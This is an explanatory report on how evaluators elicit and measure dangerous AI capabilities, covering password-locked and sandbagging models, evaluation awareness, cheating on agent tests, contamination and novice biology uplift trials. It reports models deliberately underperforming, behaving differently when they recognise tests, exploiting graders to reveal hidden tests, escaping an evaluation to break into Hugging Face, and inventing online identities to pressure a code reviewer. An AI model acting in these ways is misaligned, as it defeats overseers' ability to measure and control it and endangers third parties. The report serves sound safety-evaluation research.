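The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama but often far below its full ability. Adding more of the same examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a 2024 assessment in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude. The problem will get worse if models become more capable than the people and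 models available to write the examples.

Testers who have no good examples but can tell whether an answer is right can use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this by rewarding the locked model for correct answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability on programming and code criticism, but did worse on mathematics, where the weak model that the locked model imitated was very bad. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs at least occasionally. In one of their methods, each round produced 640 answers and trained the model on the best 64. If a model gets one answer in 10,000 right, a round has only about a 6% chance of containing a correct answer.

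### When prompting is enough

Fine-tuning requires access that outside testers often lack, so it would be useful to know when simpler methods work. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several of these methods on password-locked models and on a new kind of model whose hidden ability is harder to recover. The new kind is made with an adapted form of circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts to produce unwanted output.

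On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model. Steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, failed on both. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities of the more resistant models. Combining techniques also seemed to help, but *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

A multiple-choice test could therefore give a misleading impression of how well prompting works. Each question requires only a single letter, while writing a program or carrying out an attack requires the model to perform well over many steps. Hazard tests increasingly use these longer tasks, on which prompting did worst.

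### Training with a supervisor weaker than the model

In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) studied a harder problem, in which a model is more capable than anyone available to check its work. The model could give answers that look acceptable but are worse than it could produce, and its trainers might reward them.

The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* describes the experiment, a contest between two teams, and its results. A red team trained the large version of gpt-oss to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when its standing instructions told it to. A blue team then tried to recover its full performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and competitive programming. The blue team could supervise the training only with a weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or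 the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and ten answers known to be correct. The red team knew how the blue team would train the model and could prepare for it.

| Training | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on answers from GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
| Supervised, on answers from Llama | 40% on mathematics |
| Supervised, on the ten correct answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | almost no real gain on mathematics |
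| Supervised on weak answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |
| The same with Llama, when the model could recognise training | 36% on mathematics, 60% on science |

Reinforcement learning alone failed in two ways. When a weaker model judged the answers, the sandbagging model learned to write wrong answers that the judge found convincing, which raised its reward but not its accuracy. When the reward came from the ten correct answers, the model hardly ever tried a correct answer, so there was nothing to reinforce. Starting with supervised training, even on mediocre answers, stopped the model from sandbagging, and reinforcement learning could then improve on those answers. Greenblatt and colleagues found a hint of this in 2024, when training locked models on the weak model's own answers slightly improved their performance on two of four tasks.

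These results are more reassuring for tests of dangerous hacking skills than for tests of dangerous biology skills. A program can check whether a break-in worked, but biology testers may have neither a quick check nor ten correct answers to start from.

The last row of the table shows the most serious weakness. A model that can tell training from use can answer correctly during training, which leaves little to correct, and then sandbag again afterwards. With Llama as the supervisor, the share recovered fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, the reinforcement learning partly undid the gains from the supervised training.

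This is a severe problem for someone who wants reliable work from the model, but less severe for someone who only wants to know what it can do, because a model that answers correctly during training has shown its ability. Testers would need to use a trustworthy checker to score the model's answers during training, and the training tasks would have to be dangerous ones rather than harmless substitutes. Testers who looked only at the test after training would miss the ability.

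### Why concealment that arises by itself may be different

In all these experiments, researchers made the models hide their abilities. A password-locked model can follow the simple rule of imitating the weak model unless the password appears. A model that learned to hide an ability during ordinary training might do so for reasons that depend on the situation in complicated ways, and fine-tuning on a few examples might not undo that.

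Greenblatt and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. Their locked models at least tried to imitate good work, whereas a real model might never attempt the task in a way that reinforcement learning could reward. The researchers had also trained the ability to a high standard before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. A real model might have learned how to grow a pathogen from scattered pieces of training data and never practised it.

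One objection was that they had added the concealment at the end of training, so it might be shallow. They checked this with tiny models, of 18 million parameters, that had to apply a sequence of simple functions to a row of numbers. Some of these models learned the password rule from the start of training. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked at the end, though the amount was still small. It isn't clear how far this result applies to models thousands of times larger, but it is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning can undo only shallow concealment.

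Ryd and colleagues used short tasks, each with one question and one answer. In a long hacking exercise, a model could deliberately read the wrong file or introduce a small error at any of a hundred steps, and either would look like an ordinary mistake.

Natural sandbagging could also be easier to undo than the trained kind. The red team designed its models to resist the blue team's methods, while a model that developed sandbagging without being designed to might do it inconsistently. Nobody has a collection of natural cases to test this on. Recovery rates of 88 to 99% are good evidence that fine-tuning can defeat the kinds of deliberate concealment people know how to train into a model, but only moderate evidence that it would defeat other kinds.

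### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods to train one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for hacking, then compared both with o3 and other companies' open models. OpenAI kept the modified versions private.

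The biology version improved substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable, with help from a web browser. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On external tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

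The hacking version's gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and other methods, such as training on successful solutions or choosing the best of several proposed actions, added at most four points. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to reach 75%. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but much less so on a live system.

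These results fit the view that elicitation gaps are modest for skills a developer has already trained hard. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, used tools clumsily and gave up too soon, and its developer had already trained it to do better at all three. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffold was basic and that a better one might still have helped.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach its High threshold in either field even after this training, which contributed to the decision to release the model. In biology, the argument relies heavily on o3, because the fine-tuned model was no better than o3 overall and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. If the tests of o3 understated its abilities, the conclusion about gpt-oss would be weaker. One of the hacking tests couldn't have detected a moderate improvement, because no model completed any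 of its five practice networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues list other reasons their estimate could be too low. Their training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the original training data, and an attacker might add some back. They found no sign that the filtering had reduced the model's biology scores, which suggests that restoring the material would bring no easy gain, but they didn't test this.

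Even with these gaps, the study supports a claim of inability much more strongly than a refusal rate would. It tested ways to raise the score using roughly the resources of the assumed attacker, and it reported how much each method added.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach one?

Fine-tuning may teach a model an ability it never had. If testers train a model on hundreds of hacking exercises and its score goes up, the higher score may reveal nothing about what the original model could do. Password-locked models avoid this problem because the researchers know the ability was there before they hid it. With an ordinary model, Greenblatt and colleagues say, it isn't always clear whether fine-tuning recovered an ability or taught a new one.

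Whether fine-tuning taught the model a skill or uncovered one it already had matters little if attackers can fine-tune the model themselves. It matters more if they can use the model only through a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning. In that case, the test result would exaggerate what customers could get from the model if the testers had taught it the skill, but if they had uncovered the skill, a prompt nobody has found yet might also elicit it.

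The amount of training needed helps indicate whether fine-tuning recovered an ability or taught a new one. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, and ten correct answers can't teach it olympiad mathematics, so when a single example restores most of a model's programming performance, the ability must have been there already. Improvement on tasks outside the training is also informative. If training on web attacks also improves a model's code-breaking, the training has probably released something general. BERT's extra training had a narrower effect, since it fixed the model's errors on the swapped sentences but not on the passive ones.

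Testers could add a control by giving the same training to a weaker model. If both models improve by the same amount, the training probably taught them the ability. If only the stronger model improves sharply, it probably already had the ability, although stronger models also learn faster from a few examples. This control adds little work to an evaluation and would make a claim of hidden ability much more convincing.

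### What testers know about evaluation awareness

A model that sandbags on its own initiative would have to recognise that it was being tested. There is now plenty of evidence that models do this, and it has grown quickly. The forum summary *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. With early versions of Opus 4.6, this awareness was so common that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The summary also describes signs in the later Mythos model's internal processing that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Searching transcripts for remarks about testing would miss such cases.

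Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* covers the company's 2026 Risk Report. According to Kumari, Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company also says that a model could temporarily lower its performance on a dangerous-capability test, either because a person told it to or by its own choice. It might do so to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Kumari describes no case of this happening.

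OpenAI published *How we measure alignment* (2026) on 3 December. According to Infobae's summary, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), each generation of models is better at spotting tests, for instance from inconsistent tool responses or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation may seem artificial to the next. OpenAI warns that this could make its estimates of misbehaviour too high or too low.

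The study behind this warning, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six OpenAI models behaved when they met a warning or restriction during a long task, in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is not the direction of error people usually expect. The gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5% of the real cases.

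The models often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. When they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning itself for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling a model the right purpose substantially raised its success rate and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it, but telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. The matching of tests to real cases was approximate, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, though the experiment with the instructions doesn't depend on that matching.

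In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the Anthropic model Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. This result may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's, despite seeming at first to contradict it, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task.

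None of this shows that a model has hidden a dangerous ability. These experiments measured whether models respect warnings or cheat, and a model can change how it behaves without changing how well it can hack. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* similarly distinguishes a model that underperforms on capability tests from one that presents itself as safer than it is. A model that knows it is being tested can deliberately underperform, so testers have reason to look for this, but a low score from such a model could still mean that it tried and failed.

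### Looking for deliberate underperformance

Hsu and Arnesen's method would also work for hazard tests. Testers could give a model the same hacking tasks under two descriptions, one calling them routine security work and the other calling them a test in which a high score would delay the model's release. Reliably worse results under the second description would be direct evidence of underperformance. As with comparisons between scaffolds, detecting a ten-point difference would take nearly 400 attempts under each description. A model that believed neither description might hold back equally under both, so finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding one.

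Wrong answers can also reveal deliberate underperformance. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If it scores 5%, it must know many of the answers to avoid them. A model that sandbagged more carefully would make the mistakes a weaker model makes, as password-locked models do, and its score would look normal.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* examined whether testers could detect that kind of imitation. A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team had to identify which ones did. The blue team could study the models' answers, look at their internal processing or train them further, but it couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones. Methods that used only the models' answers failed because the imitation was so good. Simple detectors applied to the models' internal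 signals were more promising, but they could also be misled.

Testers can use fine-tuning without first deciding whether a model is sandbagging. They can train every model they assess on a few good solutions and look for an unusually large jump in its score. A jump would show that the earlier score was too low, whether the model had been hiding the ability or had only lacked practice with the format. If the score doesn't change, the kinds of concealment researchers have built so far are less likely, provided that the solutions were good and the tasks gave the model a chance to show what it had learned.

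## When test scores overstate the danger

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Sometimes the score is wrong because the model copied the answer to a hacking exercise from a website or the grader accepted a bad answer. Testers can correct these errors by watching the test more closely. In other cases the score is right, but people read too much into it because the task is easier than causing the harm, and watching more closely won't help.

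### Cheating during the test

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on the website of NIST, the American standards agency, Hamin and Edelman argue that a solution undermines a score whenever it differs from what the testers intended, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

METR (2026) couldn't reliably measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated so often. METR was using more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. In one task, Sol planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described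 the expected answer.

The result depended heavily on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The two larger ones are also far longer than any task in the set.

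How testers score cheating can change the result considerably. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 are honest successes, 30 are honest failures and 30 involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 57% if they drop those runs and 70% if they count it as success. The rate without cheating could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, because nobody knows how often the model would have succeeded honestly in the 30 runs where it cheated. Dropping those runs gives the right rate only if the model would have done as well in them as in the rest. With Sol, dropping the cheating runs also left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks.

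So METR relied instead on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI's staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested the effect of telling models not to cheat. They gave 22 models web access and ran them on 23 medium-difficulty capture-the-flag exercises from Cybench, a widely used hacking benchmark. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every run for cheating, and a person settled the disagreements. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Nearly all the cheating involved searching the web for the answers.

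Kouremetis and colleagues then repeated the runs with an added instruction to solve each exercise legitimately and not to look up the flag or the solution. Some models went on to solve honestly about as many tasks as they had previously passed by any means:

| Model | Passed without the instruction | Of these, without cheating | Solved without cheating after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
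| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 12 | 7 | 6 |

If testers had marked Opus 4.8's cheating as failure, they would have reported that it solved 8 of 23 tasks when it could solve 20. Its cheating had inflated its raw score and hidden how many tasks it could solve without cheating. Qwen 3.6 Max shows no such effect, so some of its passes probably did depend on cheating. The average share of tasks solved without cheating rose to 36.0%, closing about two-thirds of the gap between the two original averages.

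Each model attempted each task only once under each instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can shift a model's total by about four tasks. Even in a run without cheating, a model could have remembered a solution from training. The wording of the instruction may also matter. Under a sterner warning that threatened automatic failure, Opus 4.8 stopped cheating entirely but solved only 14 tasks.

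AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in its hacking tests. According to The Decoder, the share of runs with at least one attempt ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI says its staff review transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. Cheating is therefore unlikely to explain its findings about large token budgets. But AISI expects the checks to become harder as models improve, and asking the models about their cheating does not help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

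### Solutions in the training data

If a model looks up an answer during a test, the search appears in the transcript. Contamination is harder to spot, because a model that memorized a solution in training can produce it without searching.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) looked for contamination by comparing old hacking exercises with new ones. The old set was 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, and many of the challenges have solutions online. The new ones came from five competitions in 2025, and the models attempted them while the competitions were in progress. Three models, each in two scaffolds, solved an average of 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones, with up to three attempts at each.

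Contamination would explain this gap, but so would harder competitions in 2025. Competition ratings suggest that the two sets were about equally difficult, but the ratings are rough, so Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. They also told two of the models to rely only on reasoning, not on prior knowledge of the challenge, and the number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. That drop could be due to chance, and the instruction may also have kept the models from using legitimate general knowledge.

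They found a much clearer case of a leak during the test itself. When they gave one scaffold a web search tool, its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags, and printed the one it needed.

Published solutions don't always raise scores. In *AICrypto* (2025), a test of code-breaking skills, 85 of the 150 hacking challenges had official solutions online, and models tended to do worse on those than on the others. Organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges, so contamination may still have raised some scores. But the result does mean that testers can't correct for contamination by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

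A memorised flag is useless to an attacker, but memorised details of a published software vulnerability can still be useful because some organisations never install the fix. Testers who want to know what a model could do to a real company therefore shouldn't treat everything it remembers as contamination.

### One test, both errors

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* gives further reasons why benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that resemble benchmark tasks, and some software for running benchmarks is also used for training. A model can then do well on test questions it has never seen but badly on other kinds of work. Benchmarks can also understate ability, because testers who need hundreds of runs to estimate an average can't spend much on each one. One experiment, in which Anthropic's agents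 wrote a program that translates code into a form computers can run, cost about $20,000. A benchmark of hundreds of such projects would cost millions.

The paper recommends supplementing benchmarks with a few long tasks in real settings, where people read the full record of each run and help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. In the paper's trial of this method, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

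People had to step in five times. Apple's rules or a software crash caused four of these interventions, and only one came from a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. An automatic test without human help would probably have recorded a failure. But Apple's approval made the work look better than it was. The app had a sound switch that did nothing, and the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form.

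This was a single run, so it shows that the agent can do the task but not how often it would succeed. The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking whether Apple had replied.

### What a correct score leaves out

A test can be scored accurately and still measure the wrong thing. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, describes a biology test in which testers add errors to published laboratory protocols and ask a model to find them. A model that does this well might also be able to help someone whose experiment has failed, but the test doesn't show that it can. The testers give the model the full protocol and tell it there is an error, while a novice in a laboratory may not notice the mistake or may describe it badly.

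Hacking tests have a similar problem. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that a model's performance on individual steps doesn't reliably predict whether it can carry out a full attack. It recommends tests in which the model has to find its own targets, move between several machines, combine security flaws and face active defenders. AISI's practice networks require many connected steps but have no active defenders.

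CSIS describes a study in which non-experts wrote a protocol for recovering a virus, with either a leading model or only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. The study measured only what they wrote, so we can't conclude from it that models make novices several times more likely to produce a virus.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) compared how novices with and without a model's help performed in a real laboratory. This kind of experiment is called an uplift study. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet, including YouTube, but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,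 without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

Over eight weeks, the participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth, but no protocols or training on the machines. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

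Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). That difference is far too small to suggest that the models hindered people. Many more people succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% of those with models and 55.3% of those without, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that access to AI models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are compatible with a slight disadvantage or with more than double the chance of success, but they make a tenfold increase very unlikely. Participants with AI models also tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish.

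Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. A written test would largely miss these obstacles.

### How much the trial can rule out

The trial is strong evidence that models with high scores on written biology tests in mid-2025 didn't greatly improve novices' performance in the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about what models can do now, because most of the models were available by June 2025 and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes with DNA sequences might help most on the task where these models did badly.

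Another limitation is that few people completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the model group. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the main result would probably not have shown a real effect of that size.

The novices may also have elicited less from the models than better-prepared people would have. All of them had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture. A photograph of the cells might have helped a model spot a problem. Using the models more doesn't seem to help, because heavier users were no more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overestimate how much models help untrained novices, and that their own trial may underestimate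 what more proficient novices could achieve. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. The laboratory and materials were already there, and participants did each task separately instead of using the product of one in the next. Someone working in secret would have to find equipment and buy supplies without attracting attention. Better help from a model might make little difference to a person who can't do that.

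The result is also weak evidence about experts. CSIS reports that researchers used models trained on genetic data to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. These researchers had a laboratory and knew which designs to test, so they could use model abilities that would have been useless to most of the trial's participants.

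### Break-ins outside the test

In hacking, there is now direct evidence that ability carries over from tests to real targets. CSIS, citing OpenAI's preliminary account, reports that OpenAI's models escaped from an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. The models used a previously unknown flaw, gained greater access rights and moved between systems. They reached Hugging Face's live systems and took solutions to the test they were supposed to be doing. Other leading models have since escaped from hacking evaluations, according to CSIS.

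These events are strong evidence that models can succeed outside tidy exercises. Nobody had designed Hugging Face's network as a puzzle with a solution, and the company had reasons to keep intruders out. The models had to find a way in and connect the steps themselves. At least some of the skill that testers see on practice networks is therefore real.

The break-in doesn't show how often such an attack would work. Estimating that would require knowing how many times models had tried to break into comparable companies and failed, and failed attempts are less likely to become public. It also doesn't show what an ordinary criminal could do, because the models were running inside OpenAI under conditions that a customer wouldn't have. The incident is almost no evidence about biological weapons, which require physical materials and manual skill that hacking doesn't.

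eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* describes 19 cases in which models tested by AISI took unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the person reviewing it. Most of the attempts fell short of a successful attack, and none caused real harm. AISI had switched off safeguards and allowed unrestricted internet access to see the most the models could do.

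In another case, described in AISI's post on cheating, testers had accidentally made a hacking task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems. This suggests active defenders can make a large difference.

These incidents also complicate the usual way of scoring cheating. If a model breaks into another company to steal the answers, testers are right to score the attempt as a failure. But the break-in is much stronger evidence of hacking ability than the exercise could have provided, and the score alone leaves it out. Testers should therefore report how a model cheated as well as how often, and assess any real attack separately.

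### Measuring the two errors separately

The same evaluation can understate what a model can do and overstate the danger that results. If an attacker can cause the harm only by first succeeding at something like the test task, then

chance of harm = chance of succeeding at the task × chance that success leads to harm.

Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 20% of attempts, and an attacker with a better scaffold and a larger budget could raise this to 50%. If only one in ten of those successes would carry over to a company with active defenders, the attacker's chance of breaking into the company is 5%. The test score understates the model's ability on the practice network by 30 points, but anyone who reads it as the chance of a real break-in overstates that chance by 15 points.

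Testers could measure both effects by running the same model on two versions of a network, one with defenders and one without, and using both a basic set-up and the strongest one they can build. In the example, they might get these results:

| Set-up | No defenders | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20% | 2% |
| Strongest available | 50% | 5% |

Comparing the figures within a column shows how much the basic set-up understated the model's ability, and comparing those within a row shows how much the missing defenders inflated the result. The two effects may not be independent, since a better scaffold might be especially helpful to the model in avoiding detection. In that case the bottom-right figure would be higher than 5%, and testers who had measured each effect separately would miss the increase.

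The networks would have to be new, so that no solutions could have leaked. Testers would also need to check how the model succeeded each time. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that a record of each run can show which individual solutions a model earned, while a comparison of average scores on old and new exercises can't.

For biology, a new laboratory trial could add a third group to the two that Hong and colleagues had. One group would have the internet, another would have a current model as well, and the third would have the same model plus someone skilled at getting good answers from it. That person would need to have no knowledge of laboratory work, since their own expertise could otherwise improve the group's results. If the third group did much better than the second, novices working alone were getting less help from the model than it could give. If neither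 group with the model did better than the internet group, even though the model scored well on written tests, those scores would be a poor guide to what novices can do in a laboratory.

If 6.6% of people complete the sequence with the internet alone, such a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Researchers could use fewer people if they compared how many steps each person completes, because that also counts the progress of people who never finish.

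## How much effort to make, and how to report it

Testers can always try another prompt, tool or round of training, so elicitation has no natural end. In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR accepts that if a second team tried 100 different strategies, one of them might greatly improve a model's score within a week. No team can rule that out before a release. Testers therefore need to set a rule for when to stop and describe their work in enough detail for others to judge whether they stopped too soon.

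### When to stop

One possible rule is for testers to match a realistic attacker. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, requires developers who sign it to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds that ordinary customers will probably use.

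Matching an attacker's effort ties the testers' effort to the harm they are worried about, but they have to say who the attacker is. The Code's rules on protecting model weights describe a group of about ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. If testers used this group as the attacker for a hacking test, a team of five working for a month would put in far less time than the attackers, and would have to make up for it with advantages the attackers lack, such as a helpful-only model.

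Testers could also continue until the score stops rising. This rule is reasonable for token budgets but less useful for prompts and scaffolds. If ten ideas in a row bring no improvement, the model may have reached its limit, or the team may have run out of good ideas.

METR's guidelines offer a more practical rule, which is to read the failed runs, fix the main causes and then stop. A team can finish this in a few weeks and an outsider can check the work. The weakness is that the team has to recognise which failures it could fix.

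A safety margin lets testers stop earlier, but its size is hard to choose. A margin based on METR's eight-point gain with GPT-4 would have been far too small for Palisade's hacking tasks, where a better scaffold added about 42 points. Testers should estimate the margin from gains on similar tasks with a scaffold about as good as their own.

It makes sense to combine these rules. The choice of attacker determines which tools, budgets and training the testers should try. Reading the failed attempts shows whether easy gains remain, and the margin covers gains the testers didn't have time to find.

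### METR's procedure

METR asks testers to start with two sets of tasks, one for practice and one held back for the final score. The first step is basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best scaffold they have. At a minimum, the scaffold must let the model reason in writing, run commands, see the output and keep track of a long task. If the model still follows instructions noticeably worse than its predecessors did, this step isn't finished. When testers have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that scores highest.

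They then run the practice tasks and sort the failures by how easily more work would fix them. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would help on almost any task, so it shows very little about the model's ability. A real failure has no obvious fix. A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the same fix might make the model worse at other tasks. Here is how METR's rules would apply to three failures in a hacking exercise:

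| What goes wrong | Type | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds a password, then advises the user to log in and finish the job | Spurious | Fix it wherever it appears, including in the final test |
| The model checks every file so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Trade-off | Either fix it wherever it appears, or reduce it on the practice tasks and accept what remains in the final test |
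| The model misunderstands the encryption and never finds the flaw | Real | Try to improve it on the practice tasks, then accept it in the final test |

An attentive person with no hacking expertise could spot and correct a spurious failure, and the model usually repeats the same mistake. The original InterCode set-up caused spurious failures by ending runs before the model could submit the flag.

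The line between these categories is sometimes unclear. METR classes a failure as spurious when a model gives up with plenty of tokens left, but as a trade-off when it abandons a particular approach too easily, and the two could look very similar in a transcript. METR also treats a browsing tool's failure to display one website as a trade-off if the repair would only help with that site, even though it looks like a bug.

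Testers repeat this cycle until they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with all the major types of failure. If new causes keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five most important. They run the held-out tasks only after finishing this work. If a spurious failure occurs on a held-out task, they can fix it and repeat the attempt, correct the mistake and let the model continue, or count the attempt as a success.

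That choice can greatly affect the score. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 100 final attempts, and the testers class the failures as 15 spurious, 25 trade-offs and 50 real. The raw score is 10%. It rises to 25% if they count the spurious failures as successes, and to 50% if they also count the trade-offs. These higher figures may be too high, because counting a failure as a success assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong. If the testers instead fix the cause of the spurious failures and rerun those 15 attempts, and the model succeeds in five, the score is 15%. If the threshold is 20%, the model could be above or below it, depending on which of METR's options the testers used.

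An outsider can review the work by reading the transcripts. Each failed attempt needs a short explanation of what went wrong. The failure must be real or a trade-off. The testers must also have tried to fix that kind of failure, or have a good reason for not trying, such as never having seen it on the practice tasks.

METR also lists warning signs. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, the instructions may be ambiguous or the scaffold may sometimes crash. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the held-out ones suggests the testers tuned the scaffold too closely to the practice tasks. If the testers exclude or repeat some runs and the total falls, they may be manipulating the result.

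The rules are stricter about discarding successes. Testers may change a task that seems too easy only if it has a clear bug or if a new trial with people shows it is much easier than they thought. Otherwise, a developer who wanted a low score could dismiss inconvenient successes as flukes.

At the end of testing, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that any safety margin they used is large enough. An honest team can declare this because they don't have to claim that no improvement exists. METR suggests checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try to raise the score, or by comparing the testers' forecast with what the model later achieves.

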